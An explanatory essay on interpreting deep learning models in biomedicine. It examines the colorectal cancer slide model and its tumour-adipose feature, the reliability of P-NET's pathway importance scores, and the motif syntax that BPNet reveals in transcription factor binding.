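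### From tissue slides to a risk score

After a surgeon removes a bowel tumour, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. The findings help doctors decide on chemotherapy. The decision is hard at stage II, when the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, because only a small subset of patients benefit from the drugs. At stage III, when the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, chemotherapy is standard, but doctors still have to choose the drugs and how long to give them.

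Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a system to predict from the slides which of these patients would die of their cancer. They developed it on 3,652 patients without labelling any feature of the tissue as a good or bad sign. One network finds the tumour on each slide. A second converts small square patches of that region into lists of numbers, averages the lists, and calculates a risk score f for the patient. The training formula comes from Cox regression, a standard method for survival data. It multiplies together one factor for each death from the cancer,

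e^f(i) / Σⱼ e^f(j)

and training makes the product as large as possible. Here i is the patient who died, and j runs over everyone the researchers were still following at that time, including i. Suppose three patients have scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the first patient dies first, the factor for that death is 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. If one of the others dies first, it is 0.21. The network therefore does well if it gives high scores to patients who die early.

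The team tested the system on 1,239 other patients from the same period (1984 to 2007) and on 738 later ones (2008 to 2013). Its AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was a modest 0.70 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. Nine standard clinical variables, such as age and how far the tumour had spread, together did about as well (0.68 in both groups). Combining the risk score with those variables raised the AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72, so the slides contained some information that was not in the variables.

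### Two hundred patterns or ten

To find out what the risk scores depended on, the team first tried to reproduce them from the clinical variables. The best weighted sum of those variables explained only 18 percent of the variance in the scores, so the model was doing more than indirectly measuring the cancer's stage. Wulczyn and Liu (2023) report in *Learning from deep learning* that common interpretability techniques did not help much either.

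The team then brought in another network, which other researchers had trained to judge whether everyday photographs look alike. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and patches that look similar get similar lists. A clustering program placed 200 centres among the lists from 100,000 patches, assigned each patch to its nearest centre, moved each centre to the average of its patches, and repeated these steps until the groups settled. Each group is a visual pattern. For every patient, the team calculated the percentage of tumour patches that belonged to each pattern, and fitted the sum

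risk score ≈ c + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀₀p₂₀₀

where each p is a percentage and each w a weight. A selection program also picked the ten patterns that together reproduced the scores best.

The table shows how closely each account matched the model. The typical error is the square root of 1 − R², in standard deviations of the risk scores.

| Account | R², first group | R², second group | Typical error |
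|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clinical variables | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Ten patterns | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 and 0.62 |
| 200 patterns | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.52 and 0.45 |

Each of the ten patterns in the short account contributes about 0.06 of R², while each of the other 190 adds about 0.001. Ten patterns are also few enough for pathologists to describe, whereas nobody could learn 200. But an error of 0.66 is large for a single patient. If the risk scores follow a bell curve, it is about the distance between an average patient and the cutoff for the top quarter, which the team classed as high-risk. Even all 200 patterns leave 20 to 27 percent of the variance unexplained.

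The team fitted the weights separately in each group of patients. The weight of one pattern, for example, was −0.23 in the first group and −0.04 in the second. Someone who learned the weights from the first group would therefore probably reproduce the second group's scores with an R² somewhat below 0.61.

### The out-of-focus pattern

The pathologists described one of the ten patterns as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour with cells arranged in small tubes. Low-grade tumour still resembles normal tissue. In the first group of patients, tumours with more of this pattern had lower risk scores. Focus depends on the slide and the scanner, so the pattern could be a shortcut like the letters in the corners of the COVID-19 X-rays. For instance, if technicians changed how they prepared slides over the same years that treatment improved, blur could help predict survival.

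It is also possible that the similarity network separated the blurred patches because they looked different, while the risk model responded to the tubes in the tumour and ignored the blur. That would explain why a sharp pattern of low-grade tumour with tubes had almost the same average risk score (−0.87) as the blurred one (−0.86). A researcher could test this by blurring some sharp patches and running the risk model again. The score should fall only if the blur itself affects it. Wulczyn and colleagues do not report such a test. In the second group, the weight of the blurred pattern was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

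The example also shows a risk of using patterns from one network to explain another. The 200 groups reflect differences between patches that the similarity network detects, and some of those differences may not affect the risk model's predictions.

### Tumour cells beside fat

The pattern most strongly associated with high risk scores shows small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to a lot of fat. The team named it the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. Patches with this pattern had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest pattern. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumour cells invading lymph or blood vessels, a known sign of a poor outcome, averaged 1.03.

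The percentage of a tumour's patches with TAF, as counted by the software, predicted death almost as well as the full model. Its AUROC was 0.66 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the model. TAF also predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category. This suggests that it doesn't merely show that a tumour has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall into the fat beyond, which pathologists already record. A hospital might therefore measure TAF instead of using the model, much as researchers have reduced a DNA model for Alzheimer's disease to a short list of measurements.

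This does not mean the model measures only TAF. Two scores can rank patients about equally well and still disagree about many individuals. Many stage II tumours contained no TAF, so TAF cannot explain the differences in the model's scores among those patients.

Wulczyn and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the pattern. Five annotators, two of them pathologists, studied 50 examples and practised on another 50 patches with feedback. They then sorted 200 new patches, half of which had TAF according to the clustering program. The two pathologists were right 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the time, and the other three between 90.0 and 95.5 percent.

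This is a real test of understandability, but all five annotators belonged to the research team, and sorting patches is easier than judging a whole tumour. If only 2 percent of patches had TAF, someone who was right 90 percent of the time would mark about 116 of every 1,000 patches as having TAF, and only 18 of those marks would be correct.

### Two pathologists and 258 patients

In the next study, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, two pathologists from Monza in Italy learned to recognise TAF from the published patches and further images. They practised on tumours from their own archive until they agreed on how to score it. Each then used an ordinary microscope, and no model, to examine all the tumour slides of 258 people with stage II or III colon cancer. Neither pathologist knew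 the patients’ outcomes.

They sorted the tumours into four grades. The table compares the patients' death rates with those of patients without TAF, adjusted for stage. A hazard ratio of 1.87 means that, at any given time, patients were dying at 1.87 times the rate of the comparison group.

| TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, any death (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer (95% interval) |
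|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The main analysis counted TAF as present only if it was widespread or in several places, which gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 for any death (1.07 to 2.25). The hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 1.86, but the interval was wide (0.95 to 3.62), partly because only 36 patients had a recorded death from it. In the table, the extra risk appears to come entirely from widespread TAF, so it is misleading for a pathology report to describe TAF as "present". However, the two middle grades contain too few patients to rule out a smaller effect.

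The pathologists initially chose the same grade for 72 percent of patients and agreed for 90 percent on whether TAF was widespread. The second figure corresponds to a κ of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pathologists already routinely report invasion of lymph and blood vessels, but L'Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for it on standard slides.

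This is good evidence that people can learn the pattern and use it to draw correct conclusions about patients. The evidence comes from one hospital and two pathologists who had practised together, and Google helped design the study and analyse the data. The team did not compare the pathologists' grades with the software's count on the same slides, so the pathologists may have learned a slightly different pattern from the one the software found.

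### The same discovery without a model

In 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues described TAF, pathologists in Germany independently proposed a very similar sign. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (2021) defines it as direct contact, at the tumour's advancing edge, between fat and either a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells. About a quarter of the study's 449 tumours had it, and agreement between observers (κ) was 0.77 in one set of tumours and 0.87 in the other.

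In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) looked for direct contact between tumour and fat in the published TAF patches. They found it in all 25 of the patches closest to the centre of the group, but in only 63 of the 100 TAF patches from the annotators' test. In some of the others, a band of tissue separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. A few showed inflamed fat or clusters of nerve cells that resembled tumour. None of the 125 patches without TAF showed contact.

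The pathologists who described the ten patterns had seen 15 patches of each, all chosen from near the centre of the group. A name based on the most typical patches can fit those but not many of the others in the group.

Direct contact may also be the part that matters for survival. Reitsam and colleagues found TAF in 45 of 138 tumours without direct contact. Those 45 patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the others, although the trend was weakly in that direction and the groups were small. If larger studies confirm this, the pathologists' definition is better than the model's pattern, because it leaves out patches that only look similar.

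The evidence for direct contact has grown since then. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer across seven groups with 5,932 patients, and 1.53 for death from any cause across five groups with 4,545. All the studies were retrospective, and the researchers call for prospective ones before doctors rely on the sign. The meta-analysis pooled results for direct contact, not for TAF, so it supports the general idea more than the model's version of it. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine use.

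### What the risk model responds to

None of these survival studies tested whether the risk model relies on tumour cells beside fat. The patterns came from a different network, and the team matched them to the risk scores by regression. R² measures output fidelity, so a pattern can score well because it occurs together with whatever the model uses, as happened with accounts 6a and 6b. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that TAF resembles the irregular edge of a tumour growing into its surroundings. If the risk model responded to irregular edges, and those edges usually lay beside fat, TAF would get a large weight even if the model ignored the fat.

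The design of the risk model makes part of the account faithful. The second network averages over patches before it calculates the score. If that calculation is a weighted sum, as in ordinary Cox regression, a patient's score is the average of the scores the network would give to each patch separately. The sum over patterns has the same structure, except that it treats all patches of one pattern as equal. The scores of TAF patches varied, with the middle half between 1.66 and 3.74, and the account does not explain why.

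To find that reason, researchers would have to edit the patches digitally. They could replace the fat in a TAF patch with muscle, leave the tumour cells unchanged, and see whether the score fell. They could also move the fat a short distance from the tumour cells to test whether the model responds to direct contact between the two.

This gap hardly matters to the pathologists in Monza. They tested TAF against actual deaths, so their result would stand even if the risk model ignored fat completely. The gap matters much more to a hospital that wants to use the model, because the model might also rely on blur, and TAF's success is no evidence against that.

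Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe the model, not the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions do not make it an explanation of the disease, because a model can predict outcomes correctly without working the way the disease does. They conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from other evidence.

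TAF has some of that support. Besides the survival data, Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in fat metabolism were more active in tumours with TAF. But it is still unclear whether contact with fat makes a tumour more dangerous or dangerous tumours are more likely to reach the fat.

### Is the short account a legitimate simplification?

The ten-pattern account works differently from the network and gets many individual scores wrong. Critics of post-hoc explanation, including Rudin, argue from such faults that these accounts only rationalise a model's outputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that the accounts have these faults but denies that the faults prevent understanding, because respected scientific models have them too. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, leaves out the interactions between gas molecules and fails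 at high pressure, but students still learn something from it about how gases behave.

Fleisher describes three ways idealisations like this one help. They can make a model simple enough to grasp. They can mark something as irrelevant, as the gas law does by setting the interactions to zero. They can also leave out things that matter to highlight one causal pattern. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but without them it would be harder to see how returning favours benefits the bats in the long run. Fleisher argues that LIME's weighted sums help in all three ways.

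Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection but applies a stricter rule, under which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which, to save computation, nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms spread much further. Because of this simplification, the model overestimated the farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan concludes that the leading explanation methods often fail in a similar way.

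The ten-pattern account is simple, but it breaks Sullivan's rule because it sets the weights of the other 190 patterns to zero, although together they explain another 16 to 19 percent of the variance. Fleisher's third use of idealisation can allow this omission, depending on the purpose of the explanation. Someone teaching pathologists about TAF can leave out the other patterns, because the lesson is about one sign they can look for. But a doctor explaining a high risk score to a particular patient needs to include them, since that patient's tumour may contain no TAF.

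Users also need to know where a simplification fails, just as physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes this knowledge a condition for learning from simplified accounts. An R² of 0.57 doesn't identify the patients for whom the account is badly wrong, but the team could find them by comparing the account with the model for each patient.

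Fleisher's argument is also a better defence of LIME than of this account. Fleisher defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, where one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, changes the second. LIME changes the input and records what the model does, whereas the colon cancer team compared different patients, whose tumours differ in many ways at once. The averaging step supports one causal claim, that adding high-scoring patches raises a patient's score. Showing that fat raises the score would still require an experiment on the patches.

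### Teaching people new concepts

Most explanation methods describe a model in terms that people already know. The computer scientist Been Kim and colleagues propose that people can also learn new concepts from a model. They tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with the chess program AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), had found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. That study ended with the question of whether people could learn something new from the network.

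Kim's team extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four of the world's best grandmasters studied these positions, and all four then did better than they had at the start. The study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The chess study and the colon cancer study both taught people through examples instead of definitions. The chess concepts came from inside the network the team wanted to understand, whereas TAF came from a second network. The chess concepts were also probably further from what the learners already knew. Pathologists could recognise tumour cells and fat before anyone trained a model, and the German group had noticed the combination independently. The pathologists in Monza mainly learned that a combination they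 could already see was worth counting. That probably made TAF easy to teach, and a pattern without familiar parts might take far more than 50 examples.

Expertise may sometimes make a model's patterns harder to recognize. Kim's team suspects that grandmasters and AlphaZero differ partly because people have existing ideas about when a concept applies and how important it is. Similar preconceptions might explain why the two pathologists in the patch test matched the clustering program slightly less often than the other three annotators, though five people are too few to tell.

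## Cancer networks wired like known biology: when named parts mislead

The colon cancer team named the patterns in its model's scores after training, but other researchers name a network's parts before they train it. These researchers take a database of known biology, create one unit for each gene or process in it, and connect two units only if the database links them. *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* describes DCell, which uses a yeast cell's genes to predict how well it grows, as a founding example.

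*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-NET, the best-known cancer network of this kind. P-NET distinguishes primary prostate cancer from advanced cancer that has spread and resists hormone treatment.

### How P-NET is wired

P-NET reads changes in a tumour's DNA. Each gene has three inputs, which record whether it is mutated, whether the tumour has many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost it. These inputs feed one unit for that gene, which receives no other input. Five layers containing 3,007 pathways sit above the genes. A pathway is a group of molecules that work together on a task such as controlling cell division. Genes feed narrow pathways, and these feed broader ones. The connections come from Reactome, a public database of pathways.

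Each of these layers computes

y = tanh((M ∘ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the output of the layer below, W holds the weights and b holds one constant per unit. M is a mask with a 1 wherever Reactome records a link and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ∘ means that each weight is multiplied by its entry in the mask, which removes every connection that is not in Reactome. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a network with the same units and every possible connection would have more than 270 million. Each layer also makes its own prediction, and P-NET's output is the average of these.

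Elmarakeby and colleagues used 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 advanced. On tumours held back from training, P-NET reached an AUROC of 0.93 and classified 83 percent correctly. Labelling every tumour "primary" would be correct about 67 percent of the time. On tumours from two other studies, P-NET correctly classified 73 percent of the primary ones and 80 percent of the advanced ones.

### From importance scores to the laboratory

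The team used the attribution method DeepLIFT to find out which units mattered. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for a tumour with its output for a reference input, and divides the difference among the units of a layer so that their scores add up to it. The team summed each unit's scores over the test tumours and took the absolute value of the total. A unit that raises the prediction for some tumours and lowers it equally for others therefore scores zero. Units with many connections tended to score high, so the team divided a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the mean.

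The top genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all of which researchers had already linked to advanced prostate cancer. A less expected one was MDM4, which can block the tumour-suppressing protein made from TP53. The team followed it up in several ways:

- Advanced tumours had extra copies of MDM4 more often than primary ones.
- In an earlier experiment that had tested 17,255 gene sequences in prostate cancer cells, extra MDM4 activity helped the cells resist the drug enzalutamide.
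- Disabling MDM4 in four cell lines cut the number of living cells by about 50 to 80 percent.
- A drug that inhibits MDM4 and a related protein worked better on cells with normal TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53.

This is good evidence that MDM4 matters to these cells, and it gives drug developers a specific group of patients to study. It is weaker evidence that the explanation drawn from the network is faithful to how the network works. The difference in MDM4 copies was so large that a simple gene-by-gene comparison would also have flagged it, though perhaps along with many other genes.

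### What a label guarantees

The label on a gene unit is accurate by design, because only data about that gene can reach the unit. A pathway label is less reliable, because the mask determines only which genes can influence the unit. Training sets the weights, and only to improve the prediction. If TP53 is the most useful gene in a pathway, the unit may pass on the state of TP53 and ignore the pathway's other genes. The units for several other pathways that contain TP53 may do the same, even though their labels differ.

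Training also doesn't determine what a high value means. If someone reverses the signs of all the weights into and out of a pathway unit, along with its constant, P-NET's predictions stay the same. A value of 0.8 could therefore go with an overactive pathway in one trained network and a damaged one in another. P-NET takes only DNA data as input. A drug that shuts down a pathway usually doesn't change the tumour's mutations, so the value of the unit named after that pathway would stay the same.

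### Fifty retrainings and two kinds of false data

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested whether P-NET's importance scores could be trusted. They retrained the network 50 times on the same tumours, changing only the random starting weights. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the published one, and many units kept similar scores, but others did not. In the two broadest pathway layers, the published network's top-ranked unit came second in the retrained ones. Scores varied more in DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the scores from its retrained versions ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of versions gave nearly opposite scores.

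They then trained P-NET on false data, extending an approach from *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020). In one version, every gene was mutated and amplified in every advanced tumour and normal in every primary one. All genes were equally informative, so any difference in importance had to come from the wiring. Some units scored much higher than others, and the pattern was the same across training runs.

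In the other version, they kept the real DNA data but shuffled the labels, so there was nothing to learn. The AUROC fell to about 0.5, as expected. But the importance scores were about as large as those obtained with the real labels, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48.

A unit's score rose with the number of units that could feed into it, directly or through other units. P-NET's adjustment counts only direct connections, so it did not remove the bias.

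### Why a large pathway scores high

A made-up network shows how this happens. It has two pathway units, one that takes input from 16 genes and another that takes input from a single gene. Each unit is a weighted sum of its genes, and the prediction is the sum of the two units. A unit's score is the size of its contribution to the prediction for a tumour in which all 17 genes are altered.

Suppose first that all 17 genes are altered in every advanced tumour and in no primary one. If the weights start at zero, training raises them equally, because the inputs are identical, and stops when the prediction for advanced tumours reaches 1. Each weight is then 1/17, so the large pathway scores 16/17, or about 0.94.

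With shuffled labels, each gene gets a small weight by chance, say 0.1 up or down. These weights partly cancel when added, so the typical size of the sum is √16 × 0.1, or 0.4, for the large pathway and 0.1 for the small one. Suppose that with the true labels, only the gene in the small pathway matters, and its true weight is 0.3. Chance still affects that weight, so the small pathway's typical score is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32.

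| Data | Pathway with 16 genes | Pathway with 1 gene |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene is a perfect sign | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only the gene in the small pathway matters | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The large pathway ranks first every time, even when none of its genes is related to the disease. Subtracting the second row from the third gives 0 for the large pathway and 0.22 for the small one, which ranks them correctly.

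### The correction and its limits

Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose this kind of subtraction. They average each unit's score over many retrained networks, then subtract its average score over networks trained on shuffled labels. AR and MDM4 kept clearly positive scores, but TP53's score was negative. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that network bias drives TP53's importance.

The conclusion about TP53 is too strong. If the informative gene in the example belonged to the large pathway instead, that pathway would typically score √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. Subtraction would leave 0.1, less than half of what the same gene contributed in the small pathway. The correction therefore underrates well-connected units. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also rescale the real and shuffled scores to the same distribution before subtracting, so the differences average zero and some units must be negative.

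Shuffling the labels also leaves the real mutations in place, so the shuffled scores may reflect how often a gene is mutated as well as how it is connected in the network. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) gave P-NET data with no real signal and found that their test gene ranked higher the more often it was mutated. TP53 is one of the most frequently mutated genes in cancer.

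Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers. Correlations between the raw scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the ranking had little to do with the particular disease. After correction, they ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. These results are stronger evidence against the raw scores than for the correction, because adding random noise to the scores would also have lowered the correlations.

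The case of TP53 also shows why agreement with the literature is a poor test of these networks. Biologists have studied some genes far more than others, and well-studied genes tend to have more recorded links. A network built from those records can rank such genes highly because of their links, and readers then take the ranking as confirmation. Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, suggest that researchers could reject or flag results that do not match existing knowledge. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* also recommends judging reliability by consistency with prior knowledge. This check can catch absurd results, but it tests plausibility, and these networks are already wired according to that prior knowledge.

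### Does the real wiring matter?

If the pathways help P-NET predict, a network with the same number of random connections should do worse. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reusability report* by training 30 networks with Reactome's connections and 30 with shuffled ones. The shuffled networks were clearly less accurate.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, came to the opposite conclusion from 15 pathway-based models, including P-NET. For most of them, they kept the number of genes in each pathway but chose the genes at random. None of the 15 did significantly better with real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones. P-NET's results were:

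| Connections | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reactome | 0.899 |
| Gene-to-pathway links shuffled | 0.896 |
| Pathway-to-pathway links shuffled | 0.887 |
| Both shuffled | 0.892 |

Pedersen and colleagues tested on the same 102 patients in all 30 runs, so their results show how much the starting weights matter but not whether the advantage would hold for other patients. Caranzano and colleagues made a new split of the patients for each of their 20 runs, so their result is the better guide to performance on new patients. However, P-NET's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across those runs, so they could have missed a small benefit.

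In a shuffled network, the unit called "cell cycle" receives input from genes that have no special connection with the cell cycle. If that network predicts almost as well as the original, the original's good predictions are no evidence that its units do what their names suggest.

Shuffling also made little difference to which genes came out as important. In DeepKEGG, a network that predicts whether cancer will return, 21 of the top 100 inputs were known to be related to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 when they were random. Caranzano and colleagues think pathways help mostly because they make the network sparse, meaning that it has few connections and so fewer weights to fit.

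### When real pathways help

Sparsity helps when patients are scarce. Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with a fully connected network that had the same number of weights, and P-NET did significantly better with training sets of up to 500 tumours. That comparison can't separate the effects of the biology and the sparse layout. *DeePathNet*, which describes another pathway-based cancer model, reports a control with randomly altered pathways. Real pathways improved the classification of breast cancer subtypes and helped when samples were few, but made little difference to predictions of drug response or cancer type.

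Reviewers have found similarly mixed results. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) examined 86 papers, only 22 of which compared their network with another biologically informed one. Few developers check their explanations either. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 such models and found that developers had trained only one repeatedly and compared only one other with shuffled labels.

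Miller and colleagues, from the group behind P-NET, have since tested when its gene rankings are right. They took real mutation data, split the tumours at random into two groups, and raised the mutation rate of one gene in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. This is the best support for the rankings so far, because the researchers knew the right answer. But they planted the signal in a gene and used networks with only 10 or 100 genes, so the test did not cover pathway names.

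Another of their simulations, in which some genes differed between the groups only in how they varied together, is less encouraging for pathways. Pathway units ought to help find this kind of pattern. But with 1,000 simulated patients, about as many as in the real prostate data, strengthening the pattern almost never improved P-NET's predictions. With 10,000 patients P-NET could use it, but in one set of simulations the share of these genes it recovered fell from 80 percent when there was no simpler signal to 60 percent when other genes differed strongly in their averages.

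Miller and colleagues also added inherited mutations to the real prostate data. Predictions did not improve, but BRCA2, a gene whose inherited mutations are linked to advanced disease, rose from 388th to 78th in the ranking of 4,854 genes. When they used only rare, damaging inherited mutations, BRCA2 ranked first. The first-place ranking is weak evidence because P-NET predicted poorly from inherited mutations alone, and the simulations had shown that rankings mean little when predictions are close to chance.

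### Making the scores more stable

Developers can make importance scores more repeatable with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one. Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*, tested this with 2,560 networks that compress data from breast tumours into one score per pathway. Before averaging the scores from different runs, they had to flip the sign of some, because training does not determine a score's sign.

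As dropout increased, the scores for a given pathway agreed better between runs, with a sharp rise between 70 and 80 percent dropout. Beyond that point, the networks predicted worse, different pathways' scores became more alike, and the most informative pathways changed. A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to the disease. In a more favourable result, the most informative pathways for five breast cancer subtypes in one group of patients all ranked in the top 19 of 186 in a second group.

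For a biologist choosing what to study next, an unstable ranking may be good enough. A wrong suggestion wastes an experiment, but the experiment will usually expose the mistake, and a right suggestion may lead to a drug target such as MDM4. A doctor who reads that "cell cycle checkpoints" drove one patient's result has no experiment to expose a mistake. The phrase is easy to understand, but nobody has shown that the unit measures what it describes. Even for research, it makes sense to retrain the network and shuffle the labels before starting laboratory work. This need not take much computing power, since Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained their P-NET networks on a laptop.

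## Protein binding to DNA: rules read from a model and tested in cells

P-NET's designers built known biology into the network and relied on its units to match their labels. BPNet, which predicts where proteins bind to DNA, has no labelled units. Its developers changed its inputs to find out what it had learned, then made two of the same kinds of change in the DNA of living cells.

### Motifs and the network

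DNA is a long chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one recognises short patterns called motifs. For example, GATA1 binds to GATAA and GATTA. Most motifs in the genome have no factor attached, because binding also depends on other motifs nearby and on how tightly the cell has packed the DNA. Biologists call the rules for arranging motifs "syntax".

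In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. In their binding experiment, an enzyme digests DNA fragments from one end until it reaches the attached protein. Its stopping points form sharp peaks on either side of the protein, a pattern called a footprint.

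BPNet takes in 1,000 letters of DNA. For each factor and each of the two DNA strands, it predicts the total number of stops and how they are spread over the 1,000 positions. Training minimises

−log P(observed stops | predicted shape) + λ · (log(1 + n) − log(1 + m))²

where n is the observed total and m the predicted one. The first part penalises a wrong shape and the second a wrong total. The first layer has 64 filters, each of which scans for a pattern 25 letters wide. Nine more layers combine the matches over growing distances, so the prediction at one position can depend on letters up to 1,034 positions away.

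The team used 147,974 regions and kept those on three chromosomes for testing. In the test regions, BPNet predicted the positions of the binding peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in each region, with a rank correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeats.

### From letters to motifs

The team scored each letter with DeepLIFT, the attribution method Elmarakeby and colleagues used on P-NET. The letters' scores add up to the difference between the output for the DNA sequence and the output for a reference input (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*). The reference helps when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, as in the heart failure example, where deleting one finding changed nothing. Suppose a network adds two inputs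 and caps the result at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is also zero. With a reference in which both inputs are 0, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5. Such redundancy is likely in DNA, since almost half of the regions contained at least three motifs.

A program called TF-MoDISco then turns the scores into motifs. It adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps the stretches with unusually large totals. It then aligns these stretches, groups similar ones and averages each group (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*). For BPNet, the window was 21 letters wide, and the team used shuffled DNA to determine which totals were unusually large.

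The average can show how often each letter occurs at each position, or how much each letter contributes to the prediction. The difference mattered for 18 of the 51 motifs that the program found. These were unusually long, over 40 letters, and most came from remnants of viruses that had copied themselves across the genome. The copies are nearly identical, so the letter frequencies reproduce the whole viral sequence, while the contributions pick out the short parts that affect predicted binding. Many of the other 33 motifs were near-duplicates. The researchers chose 11 of the 33 by hand and used them to label 241,005 places in the genome.

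Two of the 11 motifs belong to Zic3 and Esrrb, factors that were not in the training data. The team ran binding experiments for both and found a strong footprint at the Zic3 motifs and a more diffuse signal at the Esrrb motifs.

### Experiments on artificial DNA

A list of motifs doesn't show how they affect one another. To find out, Avsec and colleagues generated 128 random DNA sequences, placed motif A in the middle of each, and averaged BPNet's predicted peak height for the factor that binds A. They then added motif B at distances of up to 160 letters and calculated

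effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h₀)) / h_A

Each h is the predicted height at the same position near A: h_AB with both motifs present, h_A and h_B with only one, and h₀ with neither. Subtracting h_B − h₀ removes any signal that spills over from B. If h_A is 10, h_AB is 18, h_B is 3 and h₀ is 1, the effect is 1.6, so B raises predicted binding at A by 60 percent.

In these tests, a Sox2 motif increased Nanog binding, most strongly within 35 letters, but a Nanog motif did not increase Sox2 binding. A combined motif for Oct4 and Sox2 increased the binding of the other factors from up to 150 letters away, while their motifs had little effect on Oct4 binding. This fits what biologists knew about Oct4 and Sox2, which can open up DNA wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, each holding roughly 150 letters.

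The most surprising rule was that Nanog's predicted binding rose and fell with the distance from its motif to a second Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif. A separate analysis of the letter scores found a period of about 10.5 letters. That is about one full turn of the DNA helix, so motifs at the preferred spacings lie on the same side of the molecule. Nanog may touch a partner protein on that side, or it may prefer the exposed face of DNA wound around a nucleosome, but BPNet's predictions do not show which.

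In these experiments, the researchers changed BPNet's input and recorded its output, so the rules describe what BPNet computes for such sequences, whether or not cells behave the same way. BPNet might behave differently on random DNA than on real DNA, so they also took real sequences and replaced one motif of a pair with random letters. The distances and directions were much the same, though the effects were smaller. Five networks trained on different parts of the data also produced consistent rules, unlike the retrained versions of DTox.

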